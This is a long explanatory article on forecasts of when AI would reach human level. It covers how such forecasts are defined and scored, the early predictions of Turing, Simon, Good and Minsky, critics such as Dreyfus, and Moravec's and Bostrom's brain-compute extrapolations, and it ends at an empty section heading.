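# When will AI reach human level? The forecasts for 2000, 2020 and 2050, their reasoning and their record

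## What does it mean to forecast a date for human-level AI?

Human-level artificial intelligence (AI) is a machine that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work a human can. Researchers and futurists have named dates for its arrival since 1950, many of them near 2000, 2020 or 2050. People in the field call such a forecast a timeline. It may be a single year, a range of years or a probability. Timelines are hard to check even after the date has passed, mostly because forecasters have used the same words for quite different machines and many never wrote down how sure they were.

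### What counts as human level

"High-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) is the usual term in surveys of AI researchers. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* and defined HLMI as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself the qualification, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider what machines could do, whether or not anyone was using them to do it.

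An older definition of HLMI sets a lower bar than "every task". The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, in their 2012–2013 survey, defined it as a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, and *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) used the same wording. The HLMI dates from two surveys can therefore refer to different levels of ability.

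Human-level AI is now more often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), and there is no agreed test for it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report largely drafted by language models and then checked by researchers, lists at least six definitions. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of most economically valuable work. Some forecasters define it as a system that matches the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues define it as matching the versatility of a well-educated adult across ten mental abilities, and by that measure they score OpenAI's GPT-4 at 27 percent and GPT-5 at 57 percent.

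Superintelligence is a higher bar than any of these. The standard definition is an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills and general wisdom. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* recounts that the mathematician Irving John Good had the same idea in 1965 and called it an "ultraintelligent machine".

Passing a conversation test, doing every job and surpassing every human could happen decades apart. To pass a conversation test of the kind Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a machine must exchange typed messages with a judge for five minutes without the judge reliably spotting it. Doing every job requires many skills that a chat doesn't test. Researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues in 2023 thought a machine that could install the wiring in a new house was about 17 years away. Surpassing every human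 is harder still, because a machine could do every job to a normal professional standard and still be a worse physicist than the best physicists. A forecaster could therefore, without contradiction, expect a machine to pass the conversation test by 2000, do every job by 2060 and reach superintelligence by 2080. A reader who saw only "AI by 2000" would dismiss that forecaster.

People polled at the same time distinguish between these events. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian news report, covers an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the outlet Cybernews. In it, 22.3 percent thought AGI already existed and 5.9 percent thought superintelligence did. The sample is too small for the exact percentages to be reliable.

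Much smaller changes in wording matter too. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents about every *task* and others about every *occupation*, and called the second "full automation of labor". The combined forecasts gave a 50 percent chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation of labor by 2116. This is odd, because an occupation seems to be a set of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap. They point out that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, and that the occupation question followed questions about truck drivers, surgeons and other particular jobs, which may have made people more cautious. Some respondents may also have considered when machines would be adopted, despite being told not to.

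The gap appears in surveys from more than one year. In 2016, researchers put full automation of labor 122 years away, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). In the newest round, answered in December 2024, researchers gave dates of 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for all occupations, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian outlet Portfolio.

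Interviews can reveal that researchers mean different things by human-level AI, a difference that is hidden when a survey averages their dates. *Accuracy of AI Predictions*, a page by AI Impacts, the research project behind these surveys, compares two interviews. Pei Wang took "roughly as good as humans" to mean a system that processes information on roughly human principles, even if its behavior and capabilities differed from ours. Nils Nilsson wanted to know when machines could do about 80 percent of human jobs at least as well as people.

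### The forms a forecast takes

Even when the event is clearly defined, forecasters state their predictions in different forms, and a scorer needs something different for each form. The examples in this table are invented.

| Form | Example | What a scorer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Single date | "Human-level AI in 2040" | A margin of error, and how sure the forecaster was |
| Range | "Between 2035 and 2060" | The probability the forecaster puts on the range |
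| Median | "An even chance by 2045" | More points on the same forecaster's curve, or many such forecasts |
| Probability by a year | "10 percent by 2035" | A clear yes or no at the end of 2035, and a scoring rule |
| Conditional statement | "By 2045, if research goes on undisturbed" | A ruling on whether the condition held |

Forecasts in the older literature most often give a single date, which is the hardest form to interpret. AI Impacts notes that one person "predicts" the year by which human-level AI is more likely than not, and another the year by which it is almost certain. The same person could put those two years decades apart.

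Forecasts that give a probability of arrival by a given year are the easiest to score. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better. Grace and colleagues' respondents gave a 10 percent chance of HLMI by 2027. If it does not arrive by then, the score is 0.1 squared, or 0.01, and if it does, the score is 0.9 squared, or 0.81. Somebody who always says 50 percent scores 0.25 either way. But one result is weak evidence of skill, since a 10 percent event should happen one time in ten. A better test is whether, over many forecasts, the things a person calls 10 percent likely happen about 10 percent of the time. Forecasters call this calibration, and one person's date for human-level AI is only one data point for measuring it.

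A median date is hard to refute for a similar reason. A forecaster whose median is 2045 gives a 50 percent chance that human-level AI arrives later, so its absence in 2046 would not prove the forecast wrong. In surveys, the headline date is also calculated from respondents' answers. Grace and colleagues took three year-and-probability pairs from each respondent, fitted a smooth curve to each set, averaged the curves, and found the year at which the average crosses 50 percent.

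The answer also depends on whether respondents are asked for years or for probabilities. In 2023, half of them received fixed probabilities and supplied the years, which put a 50 percent chance of HLMI 17 years out. The other half received fixed years and supplied the probabilities, which put the same chance 34 years out. Grace and colleagues do not know which way of asking is more accurate, so they weight the two equally, and the published date partly depends on that choice.

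A condition attached to a forecast can change its meaning considerably. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 70 percent chance that human-level AI will arrive this century, and gives a median year of 2060 if it does. The overall chance of human-level AI by 2060 is then 0.7 × 0.5, or 35 percent. Quoting "median 2060" without the condition would overstate that chance as 50 percent.

### Computing power and Moore's law

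Many of the best-known dates come from arguments about hardware, which use several units of computing. Ops are operations per second, where an operation is one elementary step of a computer. One MIPS is a million instructions per second. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point.

MIPS measures only speed. FLOP is a count of operations, so forecasters use it both for speed (FLOP per second) and for a total amount of work. A machine that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 100 days, or about 8.6 million seconds, performs about 8.6 × 10²¹ FLOP. An AI model's training compute is a total of this kind. The speed a computer needs to run the finished model is a separate quantity, and forecasts based on training compute can give very different dates from forecasts based on running speed.

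The growth rate comes from Moore's law, which strictly describes the density of transistors on a chip. Computing power has followed density closely, and *When Machines Outsmart Humans* (Bostrom, 2000) estimated that it had doubled every eighteen months to two years over the previous half century. By then the trend had continued through the moves from relays to vacuum tubes, to transistors and to integrated circuits. Bostrom noted that it is only an observed regularity and could stop at any time.

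If computing power doubles every *d* years, it grows by a factor of 2 to the power *t/d* in *t* years. If it doubles every two years, it doubles seven times in fourteen years and grows by a factor of 2⁷, or 128. Doubling every eighteen months gives a factor of about 645 over the same period.

A tenfold increase in computing power takes about 3.3 doublings, or just under seven years at the slower rate. So if the trend holds, a forecaster who misjudges the computing power a mind requires by a factor of ten will misjudge when computers will have it by only seven years. This tolerance for error explains much of the appeal of hardware arguments.

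### Three ingredients, and three clusters of dates

Computing power alone is not enough for human-level AI. Bostrom listed three requirements: hardware, software, and input and output mechanisms that let the machine sense the world and act on it. Most forecasts use some version of this list, explicitly or not.

He thought the input and output part was trivial, since video cameras, speakers and robotic arms already existed. He was right about the devices, but the skill to use a robotic arm well belongs under software, and that skill is a large part of why survey respondents thought AI was so far from being able to wire a house. He considered hardware harder but predictable, thanks to Moore's law. He had no such trend to extend for software. He argued that the software problem must be soluble, because human brains already solve it, and that researchers could in principle copy the brain's methods.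 But he conceded that nobody could work out rigorously how long this would take.

The three clusters of dates rest on different assumptions about these ingredients. The dates near 2000 go back to Turing, who in 1950 expected a machine to succeed in his conversation test within about fifty years and thought the main obstacle was programming. Dates around 2020 come from estimating how many operations per second a brain performs and extending Moore's law until computers match it. Using his highest estimate for the brain, Bostrom projected that this would happen before 2019. Dates around 2050 mostly come from people who accepted the hardware argument but added decades for software, as Bostrom did when he said that all three ingredients could be in place within fifty years. Later forecasters arrived at mid-century dates by other methods, some by estimating the compute needed to train a human-level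 AI and some by polling researchers.

### Why long-range forecasts are hard to grade

Several of these dates have now passed, but it is still hard to say how good this sort of forecasting is. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) examined forecasts of every kind that looked ten or more years ahead. He did this for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, which makes such forecasts in its own decisions. He looked for studies that had graded large collections of old forecasts, found serious limitations in all of them, and commissioned a new one, which had many of the same problems. His main finding was that we can learn very little from the historical record, for reasons that apply fully to AI.

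The most obvious problem with these forecasts is vague wording. Anyone can check a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, but it is harder to check a 1964 forecast that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by the same year. Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that did well on IQ tests and at nothing else would count, or one that beat people at chess. One remedy is to name a judge in advance and forecast the judge's verdict. Metaculus, a forecasting website, did this for a question about a disputed nuclear technology, naming two people to settle it and three physicists in reserve. But this is expensive, and the forecaster then has to predict the judges as well as the technology.

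Precise wording does not always help, because graders still have to decide what kind of claim a forecast is. A 1975 forecast described the antennas that ground stations for deep-space communication would have in 1985. The description was correct, but it had been correct since 1972. The commissioned study treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen, so it marked this one wrong by 13 years.

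Forecasts are also hard to judge when they lack probabilities. If half of a person's forecasts come true, the person was well calibrated if they claimed 50 percent confidence but badly overconfident if they claimed 90. Most of the forecasters in the exercises Muehlhauser examined gave no figure, or used words like "likely". Such words are easy to misread. In a story he repeats, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961 that the plan had a "fair chance". The man who wrote the phrase later said he had meant odds of three to one against.

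Even when forecasts are clearly worded and include probabilities, a high score may only mean that the questions were easy. Anyone can correctly forecast that the world will have more than five billion people in ten years. To measure skill, a grader needs to compare the forecasts with a baseline, such as an extension of the past trend or a poll of educated people from the same time, or with a "null model", the score that random guessing would earn. The psychologist Philip Tetlock could calculate a null model because he gave his forecasters fixed sets of answers, and a random guess among three options is right a third of the time. Old forecasting exercises rarely allow this calculation. For human-level AI, it is hard even to say what the naive forecast would have been, because the event had never happened and so had no past rate to extend.

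Muehlhauser does not conclude from this that long-range forecasting fails. When he went back to the figures in Tetlock's work, which people often cite for the claim that expert accuracy falls towards chance at about five years, he found a smaller decline than he had expected. On Tetlock's calibration measure, the experts' probabilities missed the actual frequencies by about 15 percentage points on short-term questions and about 16 on long-term ones. Their ability to tell which events would happen declined somewhat more, from explaining about 16 percent of the variation in outcomes to about 13 percent. However, "long-term" in those results usually meant three to five years, and the questions concerned matters like elections, growth rates and defense budgets, whereas Turing was forecasting fifty years ahead about a kind of machine nobody had built.

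## What did the first AI researchers predict, and why?

The dates near 2000 come from a handful of people, including Alan Turing, Herbert Simon, Irving John Good and Marvin Minsky. They had some good reasons to think human-level AI was possible, but much weaker reasons for the particular dates they chose.

### Turing's fifty years

Turing (1950) thought that in about fifty years it would be possible to program a computer with about 10⁹ binary digits of storage to do so well at his conversation test that, after five minutes of questions, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of making the right identification. This prediction is narrower than his reputation suggests, since a machine could meet it even if 70 percent of judges identified it correctly. He also predicted that by the end of the century educated people would speak of machines thinking without expecting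 anyone to contradict them.

Turing based his storage figure on estimates of the brain's capacity, which ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits. He favored the low end, and guessed that higher kinds of thinking used only a very small fraction of the capacity and that most of the rest held visual impressions. He therefore settled on 10⁹, at least for a game against a blind man. For comparison, he put the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at 2 × 10⁹. A store of 10⁷ was already feasible in 1950, so storage had to grow about a hundredfold. He saw no need for faster machines, because the parts of a computer that corresponded to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells.

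Turing considered programming the main problem. He wrote about 1,000 digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people working every day for fifty years would write about 1.1 × 10⁹ digits (60 × 50 × 365 × 1,000), roughly enough to fill the store, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". The fifty years is an assumption, since 600 programmers could do the same work in five years and thirty would need a hundred. The calculation shows that the job was not absurdly large, but it doesn't predict when anyone would finish it.

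Turing wanted a quicker method, so he proposed writing a program that simulated a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so that the program would be short. Educating it would take about as much work as educating a human child. He had taught one simple machine a few things using rewards and punishments, but he considered his teaching method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. He expected researchers to try one child program after another and did not estimate how many attempts they would need.

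He admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his view, and said the only satisfactory support would come from waiting until the end of the century and running the test.

### Simon's ten years, and his twenty

By 1957 there were programs to point to. Herbert Simon, later a Nobel laureate in economics, and Allen Newell had worked with J. C. Shaw on a program that discovered proofs of mathematical theorems. Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, published an address that Simon had given in Pittsburgh in November 1957 to the Operations Research Society of America, whose members used mathematics to improve the running of organizations. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints long passages of it, including four predictions for the next ten years:

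- A computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it.
- A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
- A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
- Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about them.

A machine could do any of these without being able to do the full range of human intellectual work. But in the same speech, Simon also said that "there are now in the world machines that think, that learn, and that create", and that "in a visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. He gave no date for this broader prediction. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts back to their original texts for Open Philanthropy, takes it as a sign that Simon expected highly general AI within a few decades.

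Simon and Newell based their argument on a distinction between well-structured and ill-structured problems. People can state a well-structured problem, such as scheduling a factory, in numbers and solve it by a known procedure. An ill-structured problem, such as drafting a company's sick-leave policy, has vague goals, involves words more than quantities, or has no known procedure. Simon and Newell thought most important decisions were ill-structured. People solve such problems with heuristics, rules of thumb that often work but carry no guarantee. Because the theorem-proving program also used heuristics, Simon and Newell concluded that computers could now do the kind of thinking that had seemed unique to people.

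Their other examples included a program that had learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, another that played a fair game of checkers, a computer at the University of Illinois that composed music, and one that a manufacturer was using to design small electric motors. Simon warned his audience that such programs were "still very few". His ten-year figure was a judgment based on these cases and the speed of recent research, not a calculation.

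The speech provoked some ridicule. In *Letter to the Editor—On "Heuristic Problem Solving," by Simon and Newell* (1958), the mathematician Richard Bellman offered would-be prophets a "Principle of Optimism" of never making negative predictions. In *Letter to the Editor—Reply*, Simon and Newell summarized his view of their forecasts as "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist" and set out to answer each charge. In the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*, a man who had read the papers on their chess program recalls laughing at the chess forecast because he "knew too much about chess".

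Simon had allowed ten years, but IBM's Deep Blue did not beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, until 1997, forty years after the speech. Simon never conceded much. When a computer scientist wrote to him in 1998 to ask where he had published the forecast, he replied that he regarded the four predictions as "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and that, in an equivalent position, he would make them again for the same reasons (Rapaport and Simon 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*).

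Simon's most quoted forecast came in 1960, when he wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser points out that Simon was discussing which jobs people would still have. He expected them to keep quite a few, including some manual work, operating earth-moving equipment, some unprogrammed problem solving, and services that depend on meeting face to face. This complicates the common reading of the quotation as a prediction of human-level AI by 1980.

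He reached this conclusion through the economic principle of comparative advantage. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary should still leave him the typing, because her time is worth more in the operating room. Simon likewise thought firms would use machines where their lead over people was greatest and leave the rest to people. This makes his forecast weaker than a forecast of HLMI as Grace and colleagues define it, which requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than workers. But comparative advantage applies even when machines can do everything, so Simon could expect people to keep some jobs and still claim that machines would be able to do any human work by 1980, a claim that proved badly wrong.

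### Good's moving date

Irving John Good, a British mathematician and cryptologist, predicted several times when AI would reach human level, so we can see how his view changed.

| Forecast made | Event | Date given | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | "A really useful artificial brain" | 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5 | 20 (13 to 30) |
| 1962 | Machines that design better machines and transform science | 1978 | 16 |
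| 1965 | An "ultraintelligent machine" | More likely than not within the twentieth century | Up to 35 |
| 1970 | An "ultraintelligent machine" | About 1994, plus or minus 10 years | 24 (14 to 34) |

The first forecast, Good's twenty years, applied only "if it is done during the next 100 years", which he thought more likely than not. Like the conditional medians described earlier, the figure overstates his confidence when quoted without its condition.

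In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), Good wrote that few programs had come very close to thinking, and that the speed and reliability of electronics were a better reason for optimism. He thought researchers could either analyze an intelligent activity and write a program to reproduce it, as most of them were doing, or imitate the structure of the brain. He pointed out that the second route might work even if nobody understood what intelligence was, since it may be possible to copy a structure without understanding it.

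His 1962 forecast relied on an argument about evolution. Life took billions of years to produce a baby, he reasoned, but only about a million of those years were spent in human form. He concluded that most of the difficulty must lie in reaching the intelligence of a small lizard. Getting from there to a baby's intelligence would mainly take more money, and getting to Isaac Newton's would take only a little more. People could then teach the machine how it worked and ask it to design a better one, and progress in science would become explosive. Turing had raised a similar possibility in 1951, when he said that thinking machines would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers" (Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*).

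In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) estimated that such a machine would cost about $500 million, with a range of $50 million to $5 billion. He started from the roughly ten billion neurons in the human cerebral cortex, each with perhaps a hundred branches, and added that his estimate might be too high because electronic parts would be about a million times faster than neurons. His date of 1978 does not follow from this calculation, and he introduced it with the words "for what it is worth". He also allowed that machines might stop at a lower level, where they would be excellent at retrieving information and could translate languages and write poetry at great speed, though most of the results would seem "uninspired by gifted human standards".

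Good put the event 16 years away in 1962 and 24 years away in 1970, but he remained interested in it. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which contains his 1965 forecast, opens by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

### Minsky, and what *Life* printed

Marvin Minsky, a founder of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), made two well-documented forecasts. In 1961, at the age of 33, he wrote that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". He died in 2016, before that had happened, but the word "may" makes the forecast hard to count as a failure. In 1967 he was more definite, and was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect" would remain beyond machines and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially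 solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, that means between 1992 and 1997.

A third forecast attributed to Minsky is better known than the other two, though he may never have made it. In November 1970 *Life* magazine ran an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a mobile robot at Stanford. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being. It would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and would educate itself to genius level within months. Darrach added that other researchers thought this too optimistic, and that many of them estimated 15 years.

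Minsky denied having said it. According to the histories that Muehlhauser consulted, he wrote a long rebuttal soon after the article appeared, and in an interview published in 1997 he said that Darrach had made the quotation up. Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context. He also said that Darrach described seeing the robot hurry from office to office, though nobody had given him a demonstration. Darrach misnamed the robot "Shaky" and Turing "Ronald", and claimed that the robot could explore the moon for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

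Minsky remembered holding a much vaguer view at the time, which he credited to his colleague John McCarthy, that an intelligent system would take between four and four hundred years. But Muehlhauser found no record of Minsky saying this before 1981, or of McCarthy saying anything similar before 1977, after the early optimism had collapsed. He could not find the rebuttal either. A very short forecast would also not have been unusual in the field. The roboticist Hans Moravec later wrote that McCarthy had founded his Stanford project in 1963 with the aim of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. Still, the quotation is poor evidence of what Minsky believed, because the reporter was unreliable and Minsky objected straight away. His 1967 statement is enough to show that he was optimistic.

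### Why a chess program looked like the first step

These forecasters generally assumed that continued progress from the early programs would lead to human-level AI. Chess is the clearest example. Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck recalled in 1983 that the young researchers of the 1950s and 1960s thought great chess playing would reveal "the core of human intellectual behavior". If the same principles lay behind all intelligence, researchers could isolate them in chess as well as in any other task, and then apply them to everything else.

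That assumption helps explain the forecasts. If a program that played passable checkers in 1957 already contained the essential method, researchers only had to improve it and extend it to harder problems. Many also expected to learn within a few years how people think, according to Harvey Newquist's history of the field, so the lack of a theory of the mind seemed a minor obstacle.

The assumption had weaknesses that people could have noticed at the time. Feigenbaum and McCorduck themselves mention that some brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional, and that some brilliant people play mediocre chess. Another problem was combinatorial explosion, the multiplication of possibilities as a task gets longer. A program with 30 options at each step must consider 810,000 sequences to look four steps ahead, and about 656 billion to look eight steps ahead. Heuristics cut these numbers by ignoring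 unpromising options, but a heuristic that works in a small problem may not help in a larger one. A 1982 article in *Fortune* used the term "first-step fallacy" for the mistake of seeing a simple program succeed and assuming that the same approach will eventually produce a useful thinking machine.

### Dreyfus and the other doubters

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made much the same objection in 1965, in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the RAND Corporation. In work on games, translation, problem solving and pattern recognition, he found quick success with simple cases, followed by much slower progress. He blamed the programs' method of working through explicit options by explicit rules. He argued that people first take in a situation as a whole, notice what matters in it and use the context to settle ambiguities. A good chess player, for example, is drawn to a weak spot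 on the board and only then starts counting out moves. If Dreyfus was right, better search would not supply the missing ability, because a player searches only after noticing where to look.

Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer", but Muehlhauser thinks the rest of the report makes clear that he meant a computer programmed with the techniques of the 1960s. On that reading, Dreyfus did not claim that human-level AI was impossible, only that researchers had not yet found a way to reach it, which left their dates without support.

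Most AI researchers didn't reply to Dreyfus. Muehlhauser found that those who did often misrepresented his argument, in ways that anyone could detect by checking the original. Historians disagree about how well Dreyfus made his case. McCorduck's history left Muehlhauser with the impression that Dreyfus argued poorly and knew little about AI. After reading Dreyfus's report himself, Muehlhauser concluded that it was largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons, though he admits that it is hard to set hindsight aside when reading such a document.

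Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, also judge Dreyfus to have been very prescient, and think he might have improved the field's direction if he had been less antagonistic. They compare him with the scientists who proposed the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched AI as a field. They argue that, by any reasonable standard of the time, these experts' forecasts should have been far more reliable than those of Dreyfus, an outsider, but his proved more reliable.

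Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was among the doubters even though he had attended the Dartmouth conference. In 1961 he granted that a computer could in principle imitate a brain, but only if someone could describe the brain exactly, which nobody could. He suspected that recognizing patterns and translating languages would need a different type of computer, in which no single component had a simple job of its own, and that such a machine would be very difficult to invent. Two years later he wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came.

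John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, sat on the same 1961 panel as Shannon. When Minsky offered to bet that an existing computer, the IBM 704, could eventually read handwriting faster than a person, Pierce asked how long he would have to wait, and whether he would live to see it. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider was noncommittal in 1960. He cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980, which would leave about 15 years for people and computers to work as partners, but he added that this period might be 10 years or 500.

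How common were these views? Most early AI papers contain no forecast at all, and Muehlhauser suggests that skeptics may simply have had less reason to write one. The best evidence is a survey that the British researcher Donald Michie published in 1973. In 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists, all working in machine intelligence or close to it, said when they expected computers to show intelligence at an adult human level:

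| Time from 1972 | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% |
| Between 20 and 50 years | 32% |
| More than 50 years | 42% |

The shares add up to 101 percent because of rounding. The middle respondent expected human-level AI between 1992 and 2022, and the largest group expected it after 2022. So by 1972, at least, the famous optimists were not typical of their field. Simon's twenty-year forecast would have put him in roughly the most optimistic quarter. Nobody seems to have asked the respondents how confident they were. Some of them had probably already lowered their expectations by 1972, so we can't infer from the survey what the field believed in 1960. Muehlhauser knows of no other expert survey on the question until 2005.

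### The retreat after 1973

Funders lost patience before most researchers changed their forecasts in print. In 1966 an American advisory committee reported that no machine had translated general scientific text and that there was no immediate prospect of it, and the US government stopped paying for machine translation projects. In 1973 James Lighthill delivered a critical report to the British government, which then ended its support for AI research at all but two universities. The American defense research agency DARPA cut its AI funding around the same time. Histories often call this the first "AI winter", although the computer scientist Nils Nilsson remembered the decade from 1975 as a boom, because money for practical applications kept total funding up.

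According to the histories that Muehlhauser read, most researchers had begun to see by the early to mid 1970s how hard human-level AI would be. Danny Hillis visited MIT's AI laboratory as a freshman in 1974, found it growing explosively, and wondered whether general intelligence might be close. When he joined as a graduate student a few years later, he found that the methods behind the simple demonstrations did not seem to work on larger problems.

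The forecasts became correspondingly vague. In 1977 McCarthy said that the field needed conceptual breakthroughs, or "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", and that the Einsteins had to come first. He thought this would take between five and 500 years. The range is too wide to be much of a forecast, but it reflected what researchers then knew.

Money and publicity returned in the 1980s with expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists to one narrow task. The first commercial success, R1, helped the Digital Equipment Corporation configure orders for new computers, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Yet the boom produced very few predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. A program that configures computers has no obvious way of learning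 to do anything else, and customers bought expert systems to save money. Senior researchers also remembered the predictions of the 1960s. At a 1984 panel, where the term "AI winter" came into use, several of them warned their colleagues against raising expectations too high.

Muehlhauser found only three forecasts from between 1971 and 1992 in a collection of 65, two by Moravec and one by the computer scientist David Waltz. Both men had estimated the computing power of the human brain and extended the trend in hardware until machines would match it. None of the three forecasts had much to do with expert systems.

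## Why did comparing computers with brains point to about 2020?

Forecasters arrived at dates around 2020 by estimating the brain's computing power and using Moore's law to project when computers would match it. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, worked on such estimates from the 1970s onward, and Bostrom and others used his figures.

### From the retina to the whole brain

The retina is a thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Besides detecting light, it picks out edges and movement, and about a million nerve fibers carry the results to the brain. Scientists understand it better than most of the nervous system, and robot vision programs do some of the same work. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, used this overlap to convert nerve tissue into computer instructions:

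1. A vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement.
2. The retina makes a million detections at a time, so one round takes 100 million instructions.
3. It completes about ten rounds a second, which makes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which makes 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ ops.

The last step is the weakest because it assumes that the whole brain does as much computing per cubic centimeter as the retina. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, called it a "risky extrapolation" that would have to serve until something better came along. The factor of 100,000 is also rough. He described the retina as less than a square centimeter and half a millimeter thick, or at most 0.05 cubic centimeters, which makes the brain, at 1,500 cubic centimeters, at least 30,000 times as large. Scaling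 by number of neurons would put the brain at only 10¹² ops, because by his figures the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of 1,000. He preferred volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

A computer running 10¹⁴ instructions per second would have 1,000 per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. Moravec conceded that this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can send 1,000 precisely timed pulses in a second. He had in mind efficient programs that reproduce what a group of about a thousand neurons does without simulating each neuron. Someone would have to learn what all those groups do before writing such programs.

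Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and a chess program on an ordinary computer used about 16,000 instructions per position. An ordinary computer would therefore have needed about 3 million MIPS to match Deep Blue, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Deep Blue played about as well as Kasparov, so the estimate fits if Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, which Moravec found plausible. But this supports the estimate only weakly, because nobody had measured that fraction. If the estimate had been ten times higher, Moravec could have supposed that Kasparov used a three-hundredth of his brainpower.

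### Bostrom's two pairs of dates

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, took Moravec's 10¹⁴ ops as a lower bound and worked out an upper bound by counting signals. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons. Each has about 5,000 synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to each other. A synapse carries about 100 signals a second, and Bostrom supposed that each signal contained 5 bits:

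10¹¹ × 5,000 × 100 × 5 = 2.5 × 10¹⁷

He wrote the result as 10¹⁷ ops. He thought the true value could not be much higher but might be much lower, because the brain seems to be highly redundant. Large groups of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise, and a simulation might not need to repeat all that work.

To turn these figures into dates, Bostrom started from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which ran at 1.5 × 10¹² ops, and assumed that speed would double every 12 or every 18 months. The number of doublings needed is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the target speed and the starting speed. For 10¹⁴ ops the ratio is about 67, so reaching it takes just over six doublings.

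| Target | Doublings needed | If speed doubles every 12 months | If speed doubles every 18 months | Dates Bostrom gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ ops | 6.1 | Start of 2004 | Start of 2007 | 2004 to 2008 |
| 10¹⁷ ops | 16.0 | End of 2013 | End of 2021 | |
| 2.5 × 10¹⁷ ops | 17.3 | Spring 2015 | End of 2023 | 2015 to 2024 |

The later dates, 2015 and 2024, therefore follow from the unrounded figure of 2.5 × 10¹⁷. The rounded figure would have made both dates a year or two earlier. His date of 2008 is about a year later than his assumptions imply.

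These are dates for the best experimental supercomputers. Bostrom allowed up to another ten years before people working on general AI had access to such machines, depending on funding. He also doubted that Moore's law had much predictive power beyond about fifteen years, or 2012. Computing power might well keep doubling after that, he wrote, but nobody could use the law to argue that it would. Both of his dates for the upper bound fall after 2012, so they depend on the trend beyond the period in which he considered it reliable.

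Moravec and Bostrom both thought memory would not be a separate obstacle. Computers had always had roughly one byte of memory for each operation per second. Moravec guessed that each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses stores about a byte. That makes 10¹⁴ bytes, which is also one byte for each of the 10¹⁴ operations per second he estimated for the brain. Bostrom concluded that a machine fast enough to simulate a brain would probably have enough memory too.

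### Why Moravec's date kept moving

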